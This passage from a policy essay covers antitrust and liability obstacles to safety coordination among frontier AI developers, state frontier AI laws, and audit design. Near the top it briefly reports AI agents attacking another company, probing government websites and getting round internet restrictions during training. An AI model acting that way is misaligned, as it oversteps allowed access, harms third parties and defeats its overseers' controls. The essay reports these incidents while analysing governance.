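Felstead's 2026 article quotes Anthropic's later offer to slow down if its rivals verifiably did so too. The offer depends on what rivals do, not on having a lead, so two evenly matched competitors could both meet the condition. However, either one has to slow down first or they have to slow down together, and slowing down together looks like an agreement.

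OpenAI's charter contains an older promise of this kind, to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI does. A typical trigger might be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead observed in a 2025 paper that the charter doesn't explain how to decide whether a project qualifies. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would presumably need the rival's consent to help, which could make the arrangement an agreement to restrict output.

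The pauses of 2026 happened without any such agreement:

- **OpenAI, August:** After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and work on its Astra model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Axios reported that the pause in training for deployment lasted two weeks.
- **Anthropic, August:** In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.
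- **OpenAI, September:** The company paused training and much other work on its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got round internet restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier probing of US government websites.
- **Anthropic, autumn:** The company delayed its next flagship training run.

No competitor's finding is known to have directly triggered any of these pauses. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack five days before OpenAI accepted responsibility, but Hugging Face was the victim, not a rival frontier developer. OpenAI's disclosure did play an indirect part at Anthropic by prompting the search that uncovered Anthropic's own break-ins.

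These events are good evidence that developers will sometimes stop after their own failures, but they are no evidence that a developer would stop because a competitor's test found a danger in its model or because a competitor's model had failed.

### Competition law in the United States and Europe

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the **rule of reason**, which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal **per se**, without considering the companies' reasons. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or limit output.

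A court may reject safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead's 2026 article suggests that courts might be more generous to a monitored AI pause, since many of the people at risk have no dealings with the companies. A pause triggered by a test would also be narrower than a general ban on bidding. But the developers would still be arguing, as the engineers did, that competition itself was too dangerous.

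The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil antitrust cases, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal ones. State attorneys general can also sue, as can private plaintiffs, who can seek three times their losses. So even a sympathetic federal official can't promise a developer that it won't be sued.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 provides partial protection against antitrust claims. Courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research under a contract, and companies that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss. Felstead (2025) concludes that the Act would probably cover joint design of safety tests and exchanges of technical benchmarks. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product, so it probably doesn't cover a joint pause.

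Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. It also covers decisions by associations of companies and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing. A rule of the Frontier Model Forum or the planned standards authority could therefore come under Article 101 even if the members had not signed a contract with one another.

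Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a senior European Commission official said in March that a concerted practice or an exchange of information would be enough for a case over pricing software, without proof of a formal agreement. He was discussing prices, but exchanges about AI releases would fall under the same article of EU competition law.

Article 101 also allows restrictive agreements that improve production or promote technical or economic progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is necessary, and substantial competition remains. A safety pause might qualify, but the companies would have to prove that it does. The EU's antitrust chief may be sceptical, judging by the Law360 headline *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

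### A vulnerability, a release date and an agreed delay

| | US risk | EU risk | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a vulnerability | Low if the information is technical | Low if recipients need the information | Describe the fault and the fix, and leave out product plans |
| Sharing a release date | Substantial | High | Tell only an independent evaluator |
| Agreeing to delay a model | Very high; possibly illegal per se | Very high | Each developer decides alone, or a law requires the delay |

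Suppose Anthropic discovers a sequence of requests that makes its model, and probably its competitors' models, reveal stored passwords. Warning the competitors should carry little antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a policy statement that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted such exchanges from antitrust law. The Act has an expiry date, so a company should confirm that it is still in force before relying on it.

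The exemption covers threats to information systems. It might not apply to a finding that a model could help someone design a pathogen, in which case the companies would have to rely on the rule of reason.

Excluding competitors can also create legal risk. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* mentions an argument that Project Glasswing, an Anthropic-led group that searches for security flaws, could breach the Sherman Act because its members receive exclusive access to a powerful model. A group that shares warnings should therefore publish objective conditions for joining and be able to justify cutting off a member.

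A release date is more sensitive. If OpenAI told Anthropic that its next model was eight weeks away, Anthropic might use the time for more safety tests. It might also stop hurrying to improve its own product, or delay a price cut until the launch. Felstead warns in a 2025 paper that exchanging projected release dates could weaken competition even without an agreement.

Some safety plans would indirectly reveal a model's release date. Under Musk's proposal for competitors to review major models before release, a company that received a nearly finished model could guess when it would go on sale. If an evaluator ran the competitors' tests instead, the competitors would not need to know the date or see the model. A vulnerability notice can still include the date when the sender will publish technical details, since recipients need it to repair their own systems.

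The hardest case is an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to delay releasing their next models for three months. Customers would wait longer for better products, and neither company would fear losing customers to the other. A court could treat the agreement as a limit on output and refuse to consider its safety justification. Each company could instead promise only its own auditor that it will not release a model that fails a specified test, whatever its rival does. This would be much safer legally, but the commitments would no longer be reciprocal.

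Developers can agree fairly safely on many milder responses to a bad finding, such as deadlines for fixes and notices about technical faults. The more directly a response controls when a rival may sell a model, the more developers need government backing for it.

### Official guidance and exemptions in late 2026

American developers had no current general guidance on working with competitors. The two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines in December 2024. They opened a joint inquiry into replacements in February 2026 and stopped taking comments in May, but AI Central had found no replacement by July. The old guidelines would have given the leading developers little assurance anyway, because their "safety zones" covered only groups with no more than 20% of a market, or joint research that had at least three independent competitors.

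In September, Stanley Woodward, who then headed the Justice Department's antitrust work, said the government was considering updating the 2014 cyber statement to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By October, companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

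The AI guidance that the Justice Department issued on 3 December is on another subject. The memo covers how companies should control their own use of AI and what misconduct prosecutors will pursue (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

Without waiting for general guidance, developers can describe a planned arrangement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says how it may respond. A sensible first request would cover exchanging test results or incident notices. The letter wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states, though Mondaq says courts may find such guidance persuasive.

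Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that the annual defence bill already included the exemption, but Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports only an attempt to add it. There is no sign that Congress had passed it by early December. As described, the exemption would cover sharing information but not a joint pause.

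### The dispute over a waiver

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei said that competitors would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations, and that government mediation would help. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says the waiver is meant to let developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or new legislation. On 15 September OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company saw no need for a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. He cited airlines as an example of competitors that help one another with safety.

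Many antitrust specialists agree with Lehane about ordinary safety work. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Miller also thinks existing legal routes allow more than the debate suggests. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition.

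Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". PYMNTS reports in *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* that some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies feared a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. A joint limit on pace could do that by shielding the leaders from competition with one another while they kept their customers.

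The case for a waiver became stronger on 18 September, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged conduct.

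They rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to proceed without one as evidence of intent. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

The complaint is only an allegation, and public support for a slower pace is not necessarily an agreement to slow down. The Supreme Court has held that companies don't break Section 1 merely by behaving alike. But even a weak case can be expensive to defend, and a company's lawyers may reasonably want protection before its executives discuss pace with a rival.

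Amodei and Lehane were to some extent arguing about different activities. Lehane has the better argument about exchanging vulnerabilities, incident reports and test methods, which the agencies' past statements and most specialists support. But the 1993 research law and the 2014 statement give little protection to joint limits on development, so Amodei has the better argument there. His critics can accept that and still oppose the waiver, because the law creates this risk to stop leading companies from agreeing to compete less.

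### When a rival's warning becomes evidence

Suppose Anthropic tests an OpenAI model on 1 March and warns OpenAI in writing that a jailbreak makes the model help with attacks on hospital networks. OpenAI releases the model on 15 March without a fix, and in April a criminal uses the same jailbreak against a hospital. The hospital sues. Its lawyers can demand relevant documents before the trial, and they find the warning.

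The warning would help the hospital show that OpenAI knew about the risk and had time to act. The hospital would still have to prove that the model contributed to the damage and that a reasonable company would have delayed the release or added a safeguard. OpenAI could reply that the warning was vague, or that its engineers had investigated and had good reasons to think the danger was small. A careful record of that investigation might be its best defence.

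Ehsan recounts Musk saying that a developer would face "enormous" liability if it released a model after a rival raised a red flag. That prospect could deter careless releases even without an agreed penalty. But Ehsan also points out that joining a testing scheme creates a paper trail, which companies outside the scheme avoid.

A rough calculation shows when joining would pay. Suppose a developer without a testing partner has a 2% chance of an accident that causes $100 million of damage, and victims would win in court 30% of the time. Its expected liability is $600,000. A written warning from a partner would double the victims' chance of winning to 60%, but if the developer then fixed the problem and cut the chance of an accident to 0.5%, its expected liability would fall to $300,000.

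| | Chance of accident | Chance victims win | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 2% | 30% | $600,000 |
| Warning, then a fix | 0.5% | 60% | $300,000 |
| Warning ignored | 2% | 60% | $1.2 million |

A developer that expects to fix more than two-thirds of such faults would reduce its expected liability by joining, before counting the cost of the fixes, while one that expects to ignore most warnings would do better to stay out. The scheme could therefore attract careful developers and lose careless ones, unless large customers or the law required everyone to join. Staying out offers only partial protection, since a developer's own staff also write down the risks they find.

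Fear of lawsuits could also make warnings less useful. The company receiving them might ask for phone calls instead of written reports, or send every message through its lawyers, which would slow down the engineers. The sender might soften its language to avoid being accused of exaggerating to harm a competitor.

An unwise warning could also create an antitrust problem. If Anthropic wrote to OpenAI recommending that it postpone its launch until June, a plaintiff could present the letter as an invitation to coordinate release dates. Anthropic should instead describe what the model did, how to reproduce it and how severe the harm could be. OpenAI should then make its own decision about the release and record its reasons.

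### What a safe harbour would have to cover

A legal safe harbour designed only for antitrust law wouldn't protect a developer from the hospital's lawsuit, and one designed only for accident claims would leave both companies exposed to a case like *Buist*. A useful law would have to deal with several kinds of risk:

- **Competition claims:** It should protect defined safety exchanges and tests against federal, state and private cases, while excluding prices, customers and release plans.
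- **Accident claims:** It could keep the warning, but not the underlying facts, out of a lawsuit.
- **Claims against the sender:** A company that gives an honest warning should not owe damages if it turns out to be wrong. The law should not protect a deliberate falsehood.
- **Secrets:** Sending a report to a rival or an evaluator should not cost the developer its trade secret rights.

Protecting the warning has a serious drawback, because the warning may be the victim's best evidence that a company knowingly took a risk. The law could protect it only if the developer responds promptly. In the hospital example, OpenAI might keep the protection if it investigated within ten days and recorded what it did, but lose it if it ignored the warning. The developer would then have a reason to join the scheme and to act on what it learned.

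The Law Reform Institute's draft Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, which Felstead discusses in his 2025 paper, would cover part of the antitrust problem. It would exempt exchanges of information or assistance for preventing, investigating or mitigating a frontier model risk, but the federal agencies could still ask a court to stop conduct that harmed competition.

Protection for a joint pause would need stricter conditions. Felstead suggests amending the 1993 research law to allow pauses that respond to specific safety triggers through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. An independent evaluator could confirm the danger, and the pause could end after 30 days unless a public authority renewed it. The authority should consider the effect on smaller competitors and whether a narrower measure, such as removing one dangerous feature, would be enough.

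Several of the Chamber's experts would prefer guidance, because the agencies can revise it more easily than Congress can amend a law. That is a good reason to use guidance for exchanges that are probably legal already, where companies mainly need reassurance. Guidance is much less suitable for a joint pause, because a new administration can withdraw it and a private plaintiff can sue while it is still in force.

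## Fitting equal duties to unequal developers

A lawful agreement with sensible penalties can still cost one signatory far more than another, even if every clause uses the same words for both. Suppose three imaginary companies are deciding whether to sign one:

- **The large closed developer** has revenue of $20 billion a year. It sells access to its models but keeps the weights secret, and its staff use newer models that no customer has seen.
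- **The small specialist** has revenue of $50 million. It used 10²⁴ operations to train a model that designs proteins for drug companies.
- **The open-weight developer** has revenue of $300 million. It used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a general-purpose model, and it publishes the weights for anyone to download.

### Revenue and the price of an audit

If every member must have a yearly audit that costs $10 million in fees and staff time, the large developer pays 0.05% of its revenue, the open-weight developer 3.3% and the specialist 20%. The large developer would hardly notice, but the specialist would probably either refuse to sign or sell itself to a bigger company that could absorb the cost.

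A smaller company should be cheaper to audit, because it has fewer models and staff to examine. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their lightest audit would cost up to $600,000, which is 1.2% of the specialist's revenue. But an audit that light can't detect deliberate concealment, so it would reassure only rivals that already trust the specialist to be honest.

### A leader with more secrets to lose

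The developer with the most capable models will usually be the first to discover a dangerous new ability. If every member must report such discoveries, the leader tells its rivals what will soon be possible and mostly hears in return about abilities it has already seen. Its auditors and testers also see the methods its rivals would most like to copy.

In the repeated game, a developer that gives the next period a weight of 0.9 and pays an audit cost of 0.2 stays careful if the chance of detecting a breach is at least about 0.12. Suppose that describes the follower, but the leader also loses 1 unit per period through leaked secrets. The leader's total cost is then 1.2, and the detection probability it needs is:

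(1 − 0.9) × 2 / (0.9 × (3 − 1.2 − 1)) ≈ 0.28

An audit that caught 20% of breaches would be enough to deter the follower from cheating, but not the leader. If the follower realised this, it would expect the leader to cheat and would have little reason to stay careful. At a cost of about 1.78, the leader would cheat unless detection was certain. At a cost of 2, the leader would gain nothing by joining, because it would earn 1, the same as if both developers were careless.

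Reducing the leaks may be easier than finding a better audit, since deeper access might leak even more. If stricter rules for auditors halved the leader's loss to 0.5, its total cost would be 0.7 and the required probability would fall to 0.17. The same 20% audit would then restrain both companies.

The follower could also compensate the leader. The follower gains 1.8 units per period from the arrangement, while the leader gains 0.8. A transfer of 0.5 would leave each with a gain of 1.3 and bring both required probabilities to 0.17. Cash payments between competitors would raise antitrust concerns, so the follower might instead contribute more engineers and testing tools.

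### Internal use, open weights, customers and country

A duty to submit models for review before release has little effect on a company that keeps its best model for its own staff, unless the review also restricts staff access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes a voluntary federal framework under which developers can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, during which their own employees would reportedly have limited access to it. A large closed developer could lose a month of research that depended on the model, while a company that builds models only for customers would lose little beyond the delay.

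Publishing a model's weights makes some duties impossible to fulfil and others very easy. A closed developer that discovers a dangerous fault can switch the model off or add a filter within hours. An open-weight developer can correct the copy on its own website, but not the copies people have already downloaded. However, it loses few secrets when an evaluator examines its weights, because they are already public.

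A developer's customers affect how many incidents it reports. Suppose two models each cause one reportable incident per billion conversations. A developer with 10 billion conversations a month would report ten incidents a month, and one with 100 million would report one every ten months. Ranking them by number of reports would make the first seem a hundred times as dangerous, so reports should include a measure of use. Developers with government or hospital customers may also have promised them confidentiality, so the agreement should require members to include an exception for safety notices in new contracts.

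National laws may prevent some members from performing the same duty as others. In June 2026, the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. If an agreement required each member to send technical findings to all the others, similar controls could prevent an American developer from complying once a Chinese company joined.

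### Four ways to write the duties

The table applies four designs to the three companies. It assumes that a full audit costs $10 million for each of them.

| Design | Large closed developer | Small specialist | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical duties | Pays 0.05% of revenue | Pays 20% of revenue and probably stays out | Pays 3.3% of revenue and can't monitor downloaded copies |
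| Thresholds by size or computing power | Owes every duty | Owes nothing, even if its model could help design a pathogen | Owes the duties that depend on computing power, but not those that depend on revenue |
| Duties triggered by an activity | Owes checks on internal use | Owes a check on biological risks | Owes stricter tests before it publishes weights |
| Equal standards with shared costs | Pays about $29.5 million, mostly for the other two | Gets its audit for about $74,000 | Gets its audit for about $442,000 |

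Identical duties suit similar companies. Two large closed developers could owe each other the same duties with little unfairness, but the wording would fit less well as different kinds of companies joined.

**Thresholds** exempt small companies, and developers can usually tell in advance whether the duties apply to them. But thresholds are based on the size of a company or a training run, which is only a rough guide to danger. They also give developers a reason to stay just below the cutoff.

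**Activity triggers** match duties to the danger more closely. A company that lets agents work on its internal systems would have to record the agents' outside connections. One that trains on data about viruses would have to test whether its model could help someone make a pathogen. One that publishes weights would have to finish its tests before release, because it couldn't recall the model afterwards. The specialist would owe a single narrow check instead of a full audit, which should cost far less than $10 million.

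A list of activities goes out of date as companies find new uses for their models, and a company may deny that it does anything on the list. The members should revise the list each year. Every member could also make a short yearly declaration of how it trains, uses and releases models, and an auditor could check a few of them.

**Shared costs** let every company meet the same standard. In the example, three audits cost $30 million and the companies' combined revenue is $20.35 billion, so each pays about 0.15% of its revenue. The large developer might object to paying for its competitors' audits, or expect more influence over the auditors in return. Sharing costs also doesn't compensate the leader for any secrets it reveals or help the open-weight developer monitor copies it can't see.

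Members could combine the last three designs with a few identical duties. Every member would have the cheap duties, such as telling victims about a break-in. The expensive duties would apply only to members that carried out certain listed activities, and members would split the auditors' fees according to revenue. A threshold would exempt only companies that did none of the listed activities.

### Where three states draw the line

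California, New York and Illinois all chose thresholds. Illinois was the third state to adopt a comprehensive frontier AI law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says all three laws follow the same template.

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. At the chip speed used in the earlier example of a training limit, 100,000 chips would take about 29 days to perform that many operations.

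Any company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) and Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) use the same two thresholds.

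| Duty of a frontier developer | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Register and pay a fee or a share of costs | No | New York and Illinois |
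| Have a yearly independent audit | No | Illinois only |

None of the three laws covers the small specialist. Its model used only a hundredth of the computing power needed to qualify, and a model that only designs proteins probably wouldn't qualify at any size, because the laws require broad training data and the ability to perform many kinds of task. The laws also don't cover companies that run other developers' models without training their own. They wouldn't cover a general-purpose model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations either, although it might be nearly as capable as one just above the threshold.

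Rules based on revenue only partly cover a laboratory that has billions of dollars from investors but sells nothing. If it trained a frontier model, it would have to report critical safety incidents, but it wouldn't have to provide a safety framework or summaries of internal risks. Yet such a laboratory may use its models only internally, where outsiders are least likely to notice a problem.

The earlier version of New York's law might have covered that laboratory. It defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. It also covered models made by distillation if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended law uses revenue instead of spending, and its definition of a frontier model no longer mentions distillation. A company could therefore copy many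 of a frontier model's abilities into a smaller one and stay below 10²⁶ operations.

Each state's law has further gaps. California does not require audits. New York covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at its accredited universities. It requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but sets fines only for large developers that fail to do so. Illinois requires audits only of large developers, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The open-weight developer would therefore never need an audit at its present size.

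The Illinois audit rules could help a leading developer that fears leaks, because it may make auditors work on its premises and restrict their note-taking and copying. It must still show them everything they reasonably need. Under New York's law, large developers share only the state's expenses, which they pay in "pro rata shares". They still pay for their own safety work, and the law doesn't specify whether the shares depend on revenue.

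California's legislature acknowledged in the law that its thresholds might become inadequate because smaller companies' models may someday pose a significant catastrophic risk. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's technology department must recommend whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that they will qualify, and whether outsiders can verify it. A private agreement could use a similar review but let its members adopt the changes without waiting for a legislature.

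### What Nvidia would have to monitor

The White House accord has no numerical threshold. Infosecurity Magazine reports that under the accord, companies should monitor frontier models during training and deployment. Nvidia also signed it, although the company mainly sells chips.

A duty to monitor only the models that Nvidia trains or runs itself would leave out most of its business. If the duty also covered models that others train on its chips, Nvidia would need access to its customers' data centres. Those customers include companies that compete with one another, and they would be reluctant to show their supplier how they train their models. On the day he signed, Jensen Huang described data centres as "superintelligence factories", according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls data centers 'superintelligence factories'*. Nvidia sells equipment for these data centres, but that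 doesn't give it control over what happens inside them.

Nvidia could contribute more through duties that fit its role. It could keep chip sales records for auditors to compare with the chips a developer declares, and warn developers about flaws in the security features that protect model weights. AMD, another chip supplier, could do the same. However, Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that AMD's chief executive attended the White House meeting without signing.

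The two stages also mean different things for AI developers. A closed developer can monitor deployment by watching the requests that reach its servers, while an open-weight developer can watch only the copies it hosts. Internal use may not count as deployment. The three state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, and deal with internal use separately. If the accord's signatories use the same definition, neither "training" nor "deployment" would cover an unreleased model that staff used after its training ended. A reciprocal agreement should therefore name internal use, hosting, the release of weights and the supply of chips, and attach a specific duty to each.

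### Simple rules and special cases

Identical duties make breaches easier to recognise, because each developer knows what its rivals must do. If some developers are exempt, a missing report could mean that a rival cheated or that the rule didn't apply to it.

A single rule also leaves less room for bargaining. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment changed who counted as a large developer and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for each later one. Each change may have had a good reason, but if every member of a private agreement could negotiate its own exceptions, those with the most lawyers would probably get the best terms.

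Legitimacy matters too, because companies are more likely to accept a burden if they can see that their competitors share it. Companies absent from the discussions of the federal framework that Nolan describes had no way to judge whether its rules were fair. Only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it, the administration didn't plan to publish it, and a person familiar with the briefing said that key terms had no clear definition.

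The main objection to identical duties is that they can entrench the largest companies, which can spread a fixed cost over more sales. Those companies also help write the rules. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation that would, among other things, turn recent and pending state laws into national ones. National rules with the same revenue threshold as the state laws would still spare small companies the heaviest duties, so the proposal doesn't prove an attempt to exclude them. But it does give smaller developers a reason to want a say in the details.

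An exemption can also hurt a small company. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the federal framework. Nolan reports that some people think this will help their developers catch up because they face fewer obstacles, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. An agreement could reduce this risk by letting exempt companies volunteer for the checks at a price they can afford.

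Identically worded duties can favour large developers even when compliance costs nothing. *The FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill that would require licensed auditors, defines acceptable risk reduction as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models, but one has 100 million users and the other has 100,000. The larger company can claim far greater benefits, so it could justify more risk under the same standard. Limiting the risk itself, rather than weighing it against benefits, would avoid giving the larger company this advantage.

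Identical duties also tend to reflect the risks of the companies that drafted them. Two closed developers might write careful rules about filters and customer accounts but overlook what happens after someone publishes weights or trains a model on virus data. It therefore makes sense to keep the short, factual duties identical and adapt the expensive ones, even if this requires some bargaining.

### Meta's objection

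Mark Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination on 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei called for a slower pace. Thomas (2026), in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*, reports Zuckerberg's argument that users and the courts already punish unsafe companies. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," Zuckerberg wrote. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent to improve its security without first demanding that others do the same.

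If he is right, the repeated game overstates the temptation to cheat. Suppose customers left careless developers so quickly that the reward for cheating a careful rival fell from 5 to 3. A developer would then gain nothing from a careless period and would need no audit to stay careful. But customers can't punish carelessness they never see, so his argument is weakest for internal use.

Liability has limits too. Weeks before his post, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle state lawsuits that accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children, though it admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement shows that liability can be expensive, but it came only after Meta had spent years running the apps and selling ads on them. A court can also do little about an accident that costs more than the company is worth.

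Zuckerberg called independent evaluators "industry best practice" and wanted a larger and more varied group of them, according to *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026). Two weeks later, he signed the White House accord and described it as a starting point for industry-wide standards. Meta might therefore accept an agreement on audits that let each company set its own pace.

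Activity triggers could make such an agreement more attractive to Meta. Zuckerberg says that Meta devotes most of its computing power to products for users, not to AI that improves itself. If so, a duty that applied only to self-improving systems would affect Meta little, while its rivals might have to change their plans. An auditor would need to confirm how Meta uses its computing power, because nobody outside the company can currently check Zuckerberg's claim.

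Jensen Huang may be harder to persuade. He has said AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*), and he regards safety as an engineering problem for companies to solve themselves. His company, Nvidia, would also probably sell fewer chips if training slowed.

### Developers that stay outside

Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and two executives from Palantir also attended the accord's signing but didn't sign it. Their reasons aren't public, though a company that mainly hosts or applies other developers' models may have thought the accord didn't concern it. The more serious gap is abroad, where Nolan notes that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI keep releasing open-weight models uncomfortably close to the American frontier.

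An outsider that takes business from careful developers makes cheating more tempting for members, as the repeated game showed. Members can respond by making it easier to join or harder to stay out. Sharing audit fees would help smaller companies join. A developer that rejects audits could still sign up for incident notices, and a foreign developer could exchange warnings about software flaws where the law allows it. Large customers could refuse to buy models from companies without an independent check, as long as each customer decides for itself and the checks are open to every developer on fair terms.

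Members should also agree in advance what happens if an outsider catches up. They could allow any member to request a review of the duties, and give an evaluator 60 days to report whether the outsider's model is comparable. The existing duties would continue in the meantime. Without that rule, a member that wanted to leave could use almost any impressive foreign release as an excuse.

Non-member developers that publish their weights can't avoid every check. An evaluator can download the model without permission, run the same tests that members face, and publish the results. The evaluator wouldn't learn whether the developer had protected its systems or hidden an accident, but members and customers would know whether the model itself met the standard.

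## Judging results by the record of other industries

An evaluator can test a downloaded model to find out whether it meets a standard. It's harder to tell whether an agreement makes its members more careful, because they might have improved without it. Nuclear operators, chemical companies, accountants, airlines and governments have all tried to check or warn their peers, and the results vary widely.

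### What to measure

Members should begin recording results at least a year before the duties apply, or they will have nothing to compare later results with. Six measures cover most of what they need.

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches found by peers | Confirmed breaches that a peer or auditor found before the developer did | A low number can mean good conduct or weak checking |
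| Time to notice | Days from an event to its discovery, and from discovery to the notice | Events that nobody discovers never enter the average |
| Corrections made | Share of agreed fixes that a checker has seen working | A company may close a fault on paper only |
| Repeat events | Incidents whose cause members had already heard about | Members may disagree about what counts as the same cause |
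| False alarms | Findings that a second evaluator overturned | A company may accept a wrong finding to avoid a dispute |
| Staff hours | Time spent by both sides, including preparation | A cheap review may be a shallow one |

A count of reports proves very little. Suppose members send 40 notices in the first year and 80 in the second. If 100 incidents happened each year, members have become twice as open. If incidents instead doubled from 50 to 100, members reported 80% of them in both years and are no more open than before.

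Meetings are an even weaker guide to results. The American chemical industry's association held thousands of meetings and forums a year where members could discuss problems with its safety programme, but *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found no sign that its members cut pollution faster than other companies.

Corrections need a physical check. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a watchdog group's report on American nuclear regulation, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that were still missing from at least 62 plants. The regulator had declared some of those issues resolved as early as 1978. One of them, a fault that could melt a reactor's core, had reappeared four times in the eleven years since it was officially resolved. A scheme that measured success by the number of resolved issues would have counted all of these as successes.

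A developer's average time to notice incidents can rise at first because it is searching more thoroughly. If it discovers two incidents after five days each, its average is five days. If it then searches its old records and finds a third that had gone unnoticed for 95 days, the average rises to 35 days. Members should therefore report old incidents separately, so that no developer looks worse for having searched.

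They can also estimate the detection probability, which determines whether a developer gains by cheating in the repeated game. Suppose a peer finds 12 faults at a developer, an auditor working independently finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The peer found six of the auditor's ten, so it probably finds about 60% of faults, and the developer probably has about 20 in total. If both checkers looked only in the obvious places, their lists would overlap more and the estimated detection probability would be too high. Planting a few harmless faults in less obvious places would help correct for this.

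### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators made a similar mistake without serious damage. Nobody had passed the lesson on to the crew in Pennsylvania. Before the end of 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to review one another's plants and spread such lessons.

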